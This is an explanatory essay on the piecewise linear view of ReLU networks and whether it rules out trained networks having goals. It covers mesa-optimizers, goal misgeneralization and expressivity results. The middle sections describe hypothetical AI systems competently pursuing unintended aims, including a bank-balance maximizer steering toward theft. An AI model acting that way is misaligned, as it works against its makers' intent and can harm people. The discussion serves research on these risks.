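# What the piecewise linear view of neural networks implies about goals and generalization

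## ReLU networks as piecewise linear functions, and the arguments built on that

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a collection of examples. Engineers build many networks out of one simple part, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network made only of such units and weighted sums computes a piecewise linear function. It cuts the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. (The transformers behind current language models are not strictly piecewise linear.)

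The mathematics is elementary and undisputed, but people disagree about what follows from it. Researchers who worry about advanced AI ask whether training could produce a network with aims of its own that differ from what its makers intended. Some writers answer that a fitted piecewise linear function is a curve through data points, and that talk of aims misdescribes it. The programmer Zack M. Davis (2024) gives the fullest version of that answer in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*. He replaces "neural network" with the technical phrase in his title throughout, to see how much of the worry remains when the wording doesn't suggest a brain.

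The answer treats four separate inferences as one, although a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest. The inferences are that a ReLU network cannot contain an agent, that a network could not inherit a training loss as a goal, that behavior on new inputs follows from the training data, and that a network can only fail far from that data.

### Layers, training and generalization

A layer of a network takes a list of numbers x and returns Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. This is an affine map, and "linear" in "piecewise linear" loosely means affine. Stacking affine layers only produces another affine map, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). Designers therefore put a nonlinear step between the layers. With ReLU, that step replaces each number z with max(0, z). The unit that computes z is on when z is positive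 and off otherwise.

Training sets the weights and biases. The trainer collects example inputs x with their desired outputs y and picks a loss, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Mean squared error, for instance, is the average of (f(x) − y)² over the examples. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

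Isola (2024) notes in *NN Generalization*, an MIT lecture, that training minimizes the error on the examples, while people want a low error on new data. The examples come from the training distribution, and generalization is good performance on inputs that were not among them.

Fitting the training examples does not guarantee generalization. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet and Watson (2025) demonstrate this with MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They shuffle the labels, so that no relation remains between an image and its label, and train a network with one layer of 512 ReLU units. The training loss falls easily, but the loss on held-out images never improves because there is nothing to generalize.

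Networks trained on real labels do generalize, even with far more adjustable constants than examples. This surprised people because, as Davis tells it, one would expect such a function to reproduce the examples and produce nonsense everywhere else. Functions with slightly more constants than examples do behave that way, but with far more constants, generalization improves. Davis attributes this to the larger family containing simpler functions that also fit. Many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, so a training method that finds one that also works on other inputs must favor some of them over others. Researchers call this tendency the method's implicit bias.

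### Why the function is piecewise linear

Take a network with two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output:

f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Feed it one input and write down which units are on and which are off. That record is the input's activation pattern. For a unit that is on, applying ReLU is the same as multiplying by 1. For a unit that is off, it is the same as multiplying by 0. On this input, then, the whole ReLU step in the first layer does what a diagonal matrix D₁ would do, with ones on the diagonal for the units that are on and zeros for the others. A matrix D₂ does the same for the second layer. Substituting them gives

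f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out gives f(x) = Vx + a, with

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the formulas for V and a for any number of layers. The input affects V and a only through the zeros and ones in the D matrices, so inputs with the same activation pattern have the same V and a.

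The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region. A unit in the first layer is on wherever one entry of W₁x + b₁ is positive, which is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the input to a second-layer unit is also an affine function of x, so its condition gives a half-space too, and the same holds for later layers. Hein and colleagues therefore describe the region around an input as an intersection of N half-spaces, where N is the number of hidden units. A half-space is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and an intersection of convex sets is convex, so the region is as well. There are finitely many regions, because N units allow at most 2ᴺ patterns. The network's output doesn't jump where regions meet, because each step of the computation is continuous.

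Two units are enough to compute the absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Here W₁ is the column (1, −1), W₂ is the row (1, 1), and the biases are zero. For positive x, the first unit is on and the second is off, so D₁ has diagonal (1, 0), V is 1, and the output is x. For negative x, the diagonal is (0, 1), V is −1, and the output is −x. The function has a kink at zero, where both units switch.

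When a network has two inputs, its regions can be drawn in the plane, and the trading firm Jane Street published pictures of them on its blog. Each first-layer unit contributes one straight line and is on to one side of it. Eight units have 256 combinations of on and off, but eight lines can cut a plane into at most 37 pieces, so most of those combinations never occur. The boundary of a second-layer unit is straight inside each first-layer region and bends where it crosses into the next, because the formula for the unit's input changes there.

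### Activation regions and linear regions

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that much of the literature conflates two meanings of "region". An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network applies one affine map. Formally, Hanin and Rolnick define the linear regions as the connected pieces that remain after removing every input where the gradient of the network's function is discontinuous.

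Activation regions and linear regions can differ. Changing one sign in the absolute-value network gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The units still switch at zero, so there are two activation regions, but the same formula holds on both sides, so there is only one linear region. Neighboring activation regions can also merge into one linear region when a whole layer switches off, because the output then no longer depends on the earlier layers.

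Merging activation regions can produce a linear region that is not convex. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the function ReLU(ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) − ReLU(y − x)), which returns the smaller of its two inputs if both are positive and zero otherwise. The three quadrants where it is zero form a single L-shaped linear region. This region is not convex, because it contains the points (5, −1) and (−1, 5) but not their midpoint (2, 2). Activation regions are always convex. Hanin and Rolnick prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and that the two counts are very close for generic weights.

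### Goals, agents and mesa-optimizers

None of these terms refers to goals. The standard terms for the worry that Davis answers come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights, and so is a chess program that compares lines of play. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching. Ordinary image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, because they don't search, even though training selected them for low error.

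A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer in this sense. ("Mesa" is Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above".) The base objective is the criterion gradient descent used to select the model, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the model uses in its own search. No programmer writes the mesa-objective. It is whatever objective training happened to find that produced good results on the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues note that a mesa-optimizer is the network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent inside it.

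In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, a trainer rewards a system for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. Aiming for doors and aiming for red things therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and various red objects, the system might head for the doors, navigate skillfully to the red objects, or just fail. Researchers call the second outcome goal misgeneralization, which means competent behavior on new inputs in pursuit of an aim the trainers did not intend.

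"Goal" can therefore refer to something inside the system, the mesa-objective, or to a pattern in its behavior, which Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioral objective. They point out that it is easy to find one for any system. Even a bottle cap satisfies the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An objective inferred from behavior is informative only when it is simpler than a list of the behavior.

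Philosophers disagree about what counts as an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, where a reward follows the system's own actions, are agents because that kind of learning is sensitive to what outputs are good for. He does not count systems that learn from labeled examples as agents, though they also learn to give different outputs for different inputs. A definition close to Butlin's suits the present dispute. An agent is a system that selects its outputs for their effects on something outside it, and its goal is the effect it selects them for. Its policy is the function from what it observes to what it does. A ReLU network can serve as a policy, and the question is whether anything about such a function prevents a system that uses it from being an agent with a goal.

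### The function-class argument

According to the function-class argument, a trained ReLU network contains no agent, and a person who sees one there has read it in. One could list every region of the network's input space with its matrix V and vector a. The list would be enormous, but it would give the output for every possible input, and no entry would contain an aim, an option or a consequence. Searching means generating candidates and comparing them, but within a region the entire computation reduces to one matrix multiplication and one addition, which involve no comparison. Adding regions would only add more entries of the same kind.

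Davis states the premise but does not draw the conclusion. When an acquaintance asked him why the good behavior of today's networks should persist as their capabilities increase, he replied that piecewise linear functions remain piecewise linear functions "even when there are a lot of pieces", and asked what the acquaintance thought the network was doing. He writes "I can't rule it out" about the emergence of inner agents, because functions are so general that he cannot claim a function approximator could never implement an agent.

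He thinks it is more likely that someone will deliberately build an agent with networks as components than that an agent will emerge unexpectedly inside a network. His example is AlphaGo, the Go program in which one network proposes moves, another estimates who is winning, and a conventional search algorithm written by programmers uses both. He also quotes the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compared the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

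The unqualified function-class argument thus simplifies Davis's view and goes further than he does. Others reach a similar conclusion from different premises. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), calls the idea of AI deciding to kill people a category error, since AI is "math – code – computers". In a passage that Fortune (2023) reprinted, he adds that AI has no goals "because it's not alive", an argument that rests on biology rather than the type of function. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences.

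Landgrebe and Smith (2021) develop a related philosophical argument in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*. They argue that every neural network is an algorithm and therefore a "logic system", meaning a system whose behavior can be described by a fixed set of variables. Natural environments keep producing new variables and new kinds of interaction, which they say no model with a fixed set of variables can account for. They conclude that engineers cannot build an agent with even an insect's intelligence, though they accept that simpler agents are possible and count a self-driving car as one. Their reasoning would apply to any computer program, whether or not it uses ReLUs.

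### The loss argument

Second, Davis criticizes a passage in Yudkowsky's list of "lethalities", his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that loss that the AI keeps pursuing in new circumstances. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that do not explicitly pursue that goal. He thinks this is enough to defeat any safety plan that assumes a network will adopt its training objective.

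Davis agrees that the loss does not end up inside the network, but he doesn't see why anyone would want it to, or what it would mean if it did. Fitting a straight line to points in the plane by minimizing the mean squared error gives a slope and an intercept, and squared error appears in neither. "The line is just a line," he writes. During fitting, the loss determined how the choice of line depended on the points. Similarly, if the numbers 0, 0 and 3 are summarized by a single constant, minimizing squared error gives the mean, 1, and minimizing absolute error gives the median, 0. The outlying 3 affects the two results differently, but neither constant contains the loss used to choose it.

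The example reflects a difference in kind between a loss and a goal. A loss scores a candidate function on a set of examples, whereas a goal ranks states of the world. A loss can't be computed without examples, which is why Davis responds to claims about what a loss function implies by asking "Mean squared error of what?" He suspects that people who expect an inner agent with a utility function come to see gradient descent as an attempt to copy the loss into that agent, and then conclude that the method is too weak to do it. But if a loss isn't the kind of thing that can be a goal, gradient descent hasn't failed by not copying it.

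Hubinger and colleagues agree with Davis that once training ends, the model's outputs no longer depend on the base objective. They then ask what other objective the model might have acquired, but Davis thinks this question presupposes the inner agent. Several readers replied to him on this point.

### The interpolation argument

Davis argues that the training examples, rather than the loss, explain what a network does on new inputs: "the model is the dataset." He cites a saying among engineers that anyone surprised by a network has not looked closely enough at the training data. He gives the example of a system that keeps improving its estimate of how much money each action will bring into a bank account. If theft raises the balance, the system will steer toward theft. That would be disastrous but unsurprising, because the designers had the network approximate the wrong function and it generalized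 from its data as one would expect.

James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, made a stronger version of this claim on his blog Non_Interactive (2023). He wrote that with enough weights and training, practically every model trained on the same dataset converges to the same point. He had seen image generators of quite different designs produce the same images, and he concluded that a model's behavior depends on "your dataset, nothing else" and that names such as ChatGPT and Claude really refer to datasets.

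Betker's version is incomplete because a finite set of points does not determine a curve. The most defensible form of the argument adds a rule for choosing among the curves that fit. In *Deep Learning in Economics*, the economist Fernández-Villaverde (2025) states one such rule, that deep networks find the most regular function that passes through the data. In the economic models he studies, regularity is measured precisely by a Sobolev seminorm, which grows as a function's derivatives grow. Together, the data and such a rule fix the values between the examples, much as pins hold a draftsman's flexible strip in one particular shape.

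Chollet and Watson also explain why interpolation works. Images of digits fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and within that part one can morph any digit into any other through intermediate shapes that still look like digits. The digit images form a manifold, a smoothly connected set with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Averaging the pixels of two digits usually gives a smudge, so useful interpolation moves along the manifold rather than straight across the space. A network that has learned the manifold's shape from densely spaced examples can fill in the gaps between them. They write that one should never expect more from it than "crude interpolation between its training samples". Unlike Betker, they count the network's architecture as one of the things that determine the result.

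If the argument succeeds, the possibility of hidden goals is much less worrying. People could study the training data to learn what a network would do in a new situation, and an unintended goal would show up there as a pattern that the examples support.

### The extrapolation argument

New inputs may lie far outside the training data rather than between the examples. A straight line leading outward from the data eventually enters an activation region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the line can pass through each only once. In that last region the network applies a single affine map, so its output changes at a constant rate along the rest of the line. Hein and colleagues use this fact to show that, under a mild condition, ReLU classifiers become almost fully confident in some answer as an input moves away in almost any direction, even if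 the input is meaningless.

According to the extrapolation argument, this means that a network loses competence far from its training data. The training examples determined the outermost affine pieces, and there are no examples farther out to correct them. Acting well in an unfamiliar situation requires a response suited to it, but an affine piece extended beyond the data only continues the linear trend it had at the edge. Goal misgeneralization requires a network that stays competent outside its training data. If the argument is right, the maze system will wander ineffectively when it first meets blue doors, rather than seek out red objects.

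Chollet and Watson reach a strong version of this conclusion, though they derive it from curve fitting in general rather than from affine pieces. They write that networks shown anything that deviates from their training data "will break in absurd ways". One of their examples is an image classifier that never trained on sofas and labels a leopard-print sofa a leopard. They call this kind of ability local generalization, and they reserve the term "intelligent agent" for systems that can adapt on the fly to situations nobody prepared them for. By that standard, a trained network is an automaton rather than an intelligent agent.

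Chollet and Watson make one large exception, for systems that search through possible solutions or adjust their own weights while working on a problem. Their evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed so that memorized answers would not help. Between 2019 and 2025 language models grew about 50,000-fold, but without such methods their scores on the first version of the test rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which used large amounts of computing on each puzzle, scored 76%, and 88% at a much higher cost. Chollet and Watson saw the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model in o3's results. Their own version of the argument therefore covers a network that maps an input to an output in one fixed pass, but not a system that runs such a network many times during a search.

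## Which networks are piecewise linear, and how little the property excludes

The function-class argument and the extrapolation argument both assume that the network computes a piecewise linear function. Many image classifiers do, but current language models do not. However, every function agrees with some piecewise linear function on a finite set of inputs, which makes this mismatch less important.

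### Layers that are piecewise linear

Sums and compositions of piecewise linear functions are piecewise linear, so a network is piecewise linear if each of its layers is. Affine layers and ReLUs qualify. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey by Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), lists several relatives of the ReLU that also qualify. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of zeroing them, hard tanh clips numbers to the range from −1 to 1, and maxout returns the largest of several affine functions.

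In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer, standard in many image networks, computes each output from a small patch of the image and uses the same weights for every patch. Huchette and colleagues treat it as a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Convolutional networks often include max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each patch. Max pooling is piecewise linear because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and repeating the formula gives the maximum of a longer list. Residual networks add a layer's input back to its output, and a sum of piecewise linear functions is also piecewise linear. An ordinary layered network can reproduce this extra connection by carrying x forward as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

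A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities are not piecewise linear functions of the input, but the scores are. Since softmax preserves the order of the scores, the predicted label depends only on the piecewise linear part of the network.

### Attention, normalization and smooth units

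Language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Its characteristic part is the attention head, which mixes information from different positions in the text. At position i, a head computes

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Here W_Q, W_K and W_V are weight matrices, d is the number of entries in the vector W_Q xᵢ, and the sums run over the positions the head can attend to. The numbers aᵢⱼ are the attention weights, and the vectors W_V xⱼ are the values. The output oᵢ is a weighted sum of the values, and it would be linear in the input if the attention weights were constants. But the attention weights also depend on the input, so the head multiplies one function of the input by another. Removing the exponentials would not make the head piecewise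 linear, because each term would then be sᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, a product of three factors that are each linear in the input. Doubling every input vector would multiply that term by eight.

A small example shows the curvature. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0 and x, and d and all three matrices equal 1. At the position of x, the scores are 0 and x², and the output is x/(1 + exp(−x²)). When x is 1, the attention weight on x is 0.73 and the output is 0.73. When x is 2, the weight is 0.98 and the output is 1.96. Freezing the weight at 0.73 would give the straight line 0.73x, which is only 1.46 at x = 2.

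Normalization layers also break the property. RMSNorm, a common kind, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Applied to pairs of numbers, it sends every pair except (0, 0) to a circle of radius √2. An affine map sends a flat region to a flat shape, and finitely many flat shapes can't make up a circle. (The same division changes what a network does far from its training data, a later topic.)

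Many transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth unit. ReLU multiplies its input z by either 0 or 1. Swish multiplies z by 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and GELU uses a slightly different curve. Swish is always within 0.28 of ReLU. The popular SwiGLU layer, however, multiplies Swish(Wx) entry by entry by Zx, where Z is another weight matrix. Even with ReLU in place of Swish, that product would be piecewise quadratic.

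Recent language models with published weights use these parts. Alibaba's Qwen3 models combine attention with SwiGLU and RMSNorm (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes SwiGLU as standard in such models, including Llama, Mistral and OLMo. Google's Gemma 4 is a transformer that applies RMSNorm before and after its layers and also normalizes the vectors that determine the attention scores (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

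NVIDIA's model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) squares the ReLU's output, so those units are piecewise quadratic. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts, and in most layers a smooth score determines which ones. When two experts tie for the last place among those chosen, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other and make the output jump, so such a model need not be continuous.

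### What "locally linear" means for a language model

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, nevertheless wrote a language model's computation as a set of matrices. Golden ran a model on one text and froze the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the Swish factors at the values they took there. The rest of the computation is linear, so the output equals the sum, over all tokens, of a matrix times that token's input vector. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, this sum reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. On the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions in each matrix accounted for most of its effect, and several of them corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "highway".

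In a ReLU network, one matrix and one vector give the exact output throughout a region. Golden's matrices are exact only at the input they were computed from. Matrices computed a short distance away would be extremely different, and Golden states that the map is not piecewise linear. In the two-token example, freezing the attention weight at x = 1 gives the line 0.73x, which matches the output there but has the wrong slope. At x = 1.1, the true output is 0.847, the frozen line gives 0.804, and the tangent line, whose slope is 1.12, gives 0.843. The tangent is more accurate near x = 1, but it too is exact only at that point.

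A matrix that exactly reproduces a function's output at a single input is also easy to construct. For any function f and any nonzero input x, the matrix f(x)xᵀ/(xᵀx) multiplied by x gives f(x), so one cannot infer anything about the kind of function from the existence of such a matrix. Golden's matrices are more useful because they follow the model's own operations, and a researcher can use them to study how the model arrived at a particular prediction. However, they do not provide a region of inputs in which one could work out the model's behavior on other texts.

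One can also treat the smooth parts as blurred versions of hard ones. The function z/(1 + exp(−βz)) approaches ReLU as β grows, and softmax approaches picking the single highest score as the scores are multiplied by a growing constant. On this view, a smooth network has an activation pattern made of fractions instead of zeros and ones. But the fractions vary from one input to the next, so the sharp regions disappear and results about them hold only approximately. The hard version of attention isn't continuous, because its output jumps when a different token takes the highest score.

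### Every continuous piecewise linear function is a ReLU network

Taken literally, the premise of the function-class argument is therefore false for language models. Even for networks where the premise is true, the argument works only if piecewise linearity excludes some functions. A ReLU network always computes a continuous piecewise linear function. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved the converse, that every such function has a ReLU network that computes it exactly.

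Their proof relies on Wang and Sun's earlier theorem that any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of at most n + 1 affine functions. A network can compute the affine functions, find each maximum by comparing values in pairs, and add up the results. Each comparison uses the formula max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), and each round of comparisons takes one hidden layer and halves the number of candidates. The network therefore needs about log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly treats ReLU networks and continuous piecewise linear functions as the same class.

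Mathematicians conjectured that no network could find a maximum in fewer layers than the tournament. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) disproved this with a network that finds the largest of five numbers using two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. The network's formula is half of a signed sum of nine terms. If x₁ is the largest number, one term equals 2x₁ and the other eight cancel in pairs, so addition and subtraction replace some of the comparisons. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs. One hidden layer is not enough even for the maximum of three numbers. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 translated one of the paper's two proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every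 step.

The class of piecewise linear functions excludes functions that jump or curve, but a piecewise linear function can follow a curve closely over a limited range. For example, fifty segments of equal width that join points on the graph of x² between 0 and 1 stay within 0.0001 of it. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) collects the universal approximation theorems that extend this to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. One hidden layer with enough ReLUs can approximate such a function as closely as one likes. A continuous transformer is therefore approximately piecewise linear on any such set, as is every other continuous function.

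The approximation fails over an unlimited range. The function x² eventually exceeds any affine function, and sin(x) keeps oscillating beyond the point where a function with finitely many pieces becomes a straight line. The extrapolation argument relies on this restriction.

### Finite inputs and Boolean circuits

Digital inputs are finite in number. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. A language model also has finitely many possible inputs, because it accepts texts up to some maximum length, made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Golden also points out that the tokens a language model receives occupy only scattered points in the continuous space of input vectors.

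On a finite set of inputs, one can match any function exactly. Measure the distance between two inputs as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, and choose a number δ smaller than the distance between any two inputs in the set. For each input p, the function

ReLU(1 − distance(x, p)/δ)

is a bump that equals 1 at p and 0 at every other input in the set. Multiply each bump by the desired output f(p) and add the results. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the sum is a ReLU network with two hidden layers. It agrees with f on the whole set, whatever f is.

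Every language model that returns a definite list of scores for each text therefore agrees, on every text it can accept, with some piecewise linear function of its input vectors. This includes models with attention and SwiGLU, and even models whose outputs jump discontinuously. If no piecewise linear function could implement an agent's policy, then no program that maps a bounded digital input to an output could either, so the function-class argument would rule out far more than neural networks.

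The network of bumps is a lookup table, with one entry for every possible input, and nobody could build it for images or texts. Logic gates provide a more economical construction. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLUs compute the basic gates exactly:

| Gate | ReLU formula | a=0, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=0 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT a | ReLU(1 − a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a AND b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
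| a OR b | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a XOR b | ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a single layer of threshold units cannot compute it, and Huchette and colleagues recount that interest in neural networks collapsed after such negative results. A network with a hidden layer of two ReLUs can compute XOR.

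Each gate returns exactly 0 or 1, so its output can feed another gate without error building up. A Boolean circuit is a network of such gates, so one can convert any circuit into a ReLU network gate by gate. The result has roughly one unit per gate, extra units to carry values past layers that don't use them, and about as many layers as the longest chain of gates. Circuits can add numbers, compare them and select among alternatives. Any program, including a planning program, has an equivalent circuit if its input size and number of steps are limited.

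The gates work as logic only when their inputs are 0 or 1. If a and b are both 0.6, the AND formula gives 0.2, which is neither true nor false. A network with continuous inputs can first convert them into bits with a steep ramp, ReLU(cz) − ReLU(cz − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1/c. A larger c makes the ramp narrower, but because the network is continuous, some inputs always give values between 0 and 1.

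These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, and an engineer could set them by hand, but they don't show that training would find them. Berzal gives the same warning about the approximation theorems, which don't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights or that a network trained on finite data will generalize.

### Limits from size and depth

Although the class of functions is enormous, any particular network design can compute only a small part of it. An input of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions that answer yes or no for each input. A design with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³ settings, which is too few to cover all such functions of 44 bits, because 2⁴⁴ is about 1.76 × 10¹³. The same limit would apply to networks built from any other kind of unit.

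Limiting a network to few layers can greatly increase the number of units it needs. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about d²/8 to find the largest of d numbers. If the network were narrower, there would be three inputs it had to compare while the first layer's activation pattern stayed fixed. The second hidden layer would then have to compute the maximum of three numbers on its own, which is impossible. For a thousand numbers, the bound is about 125,000 units in a layer, whereas a tournament takes about 3,000 units spread over ten hidden layers.

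*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of N numbers. The bound on the width of its second layer is 2 to a power that grows like N log N, which is faster than exponential in N, though a smaller network may exist.

Arora and colleagues found a larger gap for functions of a single input. For every whole number k, they construct functions that a network with k² hidden layers can compute with k³ units, while a network with k hidden layers needs at least ½kᵏ⁺¹ − 1 units. When k is 10, a network with 100 hidden layers can compute the function with 1,000 units, while a network with 10 hidden layers needs at least about 50 billion.

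Someone who doubts that a certain network contains a planner could use limits of this kind to argue that the network has too few units or layers for the computation that planning requires. The argument would then depend on the network's size, the difficulty of the task and how many times the system runs the network before it acts.

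## How many linear regions networks have

Researchers often measure what a piecewise linear network can compute by counting its regions, since a function with more pieces can follow a more complicated shape. The largest count that a design allows grows exponentially with depth. Typical networks have far fewer regions, and the number depends mainly on how many units they have. (Most of the counts below are of activation regions, which for generic weights are only slightly more numerous than linear regions.)

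### One hidden layer

Each unit in a single hidden layer switches at a flat boundary, which is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two, and a hyperplane in general. With two inputs, we can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, the tenth line crosses the nine earlier ones at nine different points, which divide it into ten pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. In the same way, the k-th line adds k regions, so m lines make 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. Twenty lines make 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions.

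For m hyperplanes in n-dimensional space, the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m hyperplanes. The formula requires the hyperplanes to be in general position, which extends the condition about parallel lines and triple crossings to higher dimensions. The condition sounds special, but as Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023) point out in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, randomly generated hyperplanes almost surely satisfy it. Nearly every setting of the weights in a one-layer network therefore gives the same count. Training moves the boundaries, but the number of regions stays the same.

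When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!. When m is no larger than n, it equals 2ᵐ, so every combination of ReLUs being on or off occurs for some input. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and the network that Chollet and Watson trained on them had 512 ReLUs in one layer. If its hyperplanes are in general position, it has 2⁵¹² regions, or about 10¹⁵⁴. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so almost all of these regions contain none.

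### How depth multiplies pieces

Two ReLUs can compute the tent map,

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Between 0 and 1, the graph of t rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output into a second copy gives t(t(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, t(x) falls from 1 to 0, and the second copy traces another. The result has four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles that number.

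A network with L hidden layers of two units each can compute a function of one variable with 2ᴸ pieces. A single layer with the same 2L units gives at most 2L + 1 pieces, because each unit adds at most one kink. Forty units can make 1,048,576 pieces when arranged in 20 layers, but at most 41 in a single layer.

Depth helps because the first layer folds the interval in half. The inputs x and 1 − x reach the second layer as the same number, so the later layers do the same thing to both halves of the interval. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) used this effect to compare deep networks with shallow ones. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) then described every hidden layer as folding the space it receives. For example, a layer that turns the inputs x and y into |x| and |y| folds the four quadrants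 of the plane on top of one another. A boundary that a later layer adds to the folded plane then appears four times in the original plane.

The same idea gives a lower bound on the maximum number of regions for any number of inputs. Take a network with n inputs and H hidden layers of w units each, and let p be w/n rounded down. In each layer, a group of p units can fold one coordinate into a zigzag with p segments. Together the n groups cut the unit cube into a grid of pⁿ cells, and, as Berzal explains, the layer maps each cell onto the whole cube. The next layer's grid therefore repeats inside every cell. After H layers there are at least p to the power nH regions.

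*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Koba and Matsushima, 2025) gives the construction with whole-number weights and shows that the maximum number of linear regions still grows exponentially with depth when every weight and bias must be −1, 0 or 1.

Several experiments use a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. For this network, p is 16, so suitable weights give at least 16⁶ regions, about 16.8 million. Each layer can add up to 32 lines within any region made by the earlier layers, dividing it into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces, so the whole network has at most 529³ regions, about 148 million. A single layer with all 96 units gives at most 4,657 regions.

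### Random networks have far fewer regions

These lower bounds describe networks with the best possible weights, and small changes to those weights can greatly reduce the number of regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a network that computes a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth and found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removed most of the linear pieces.

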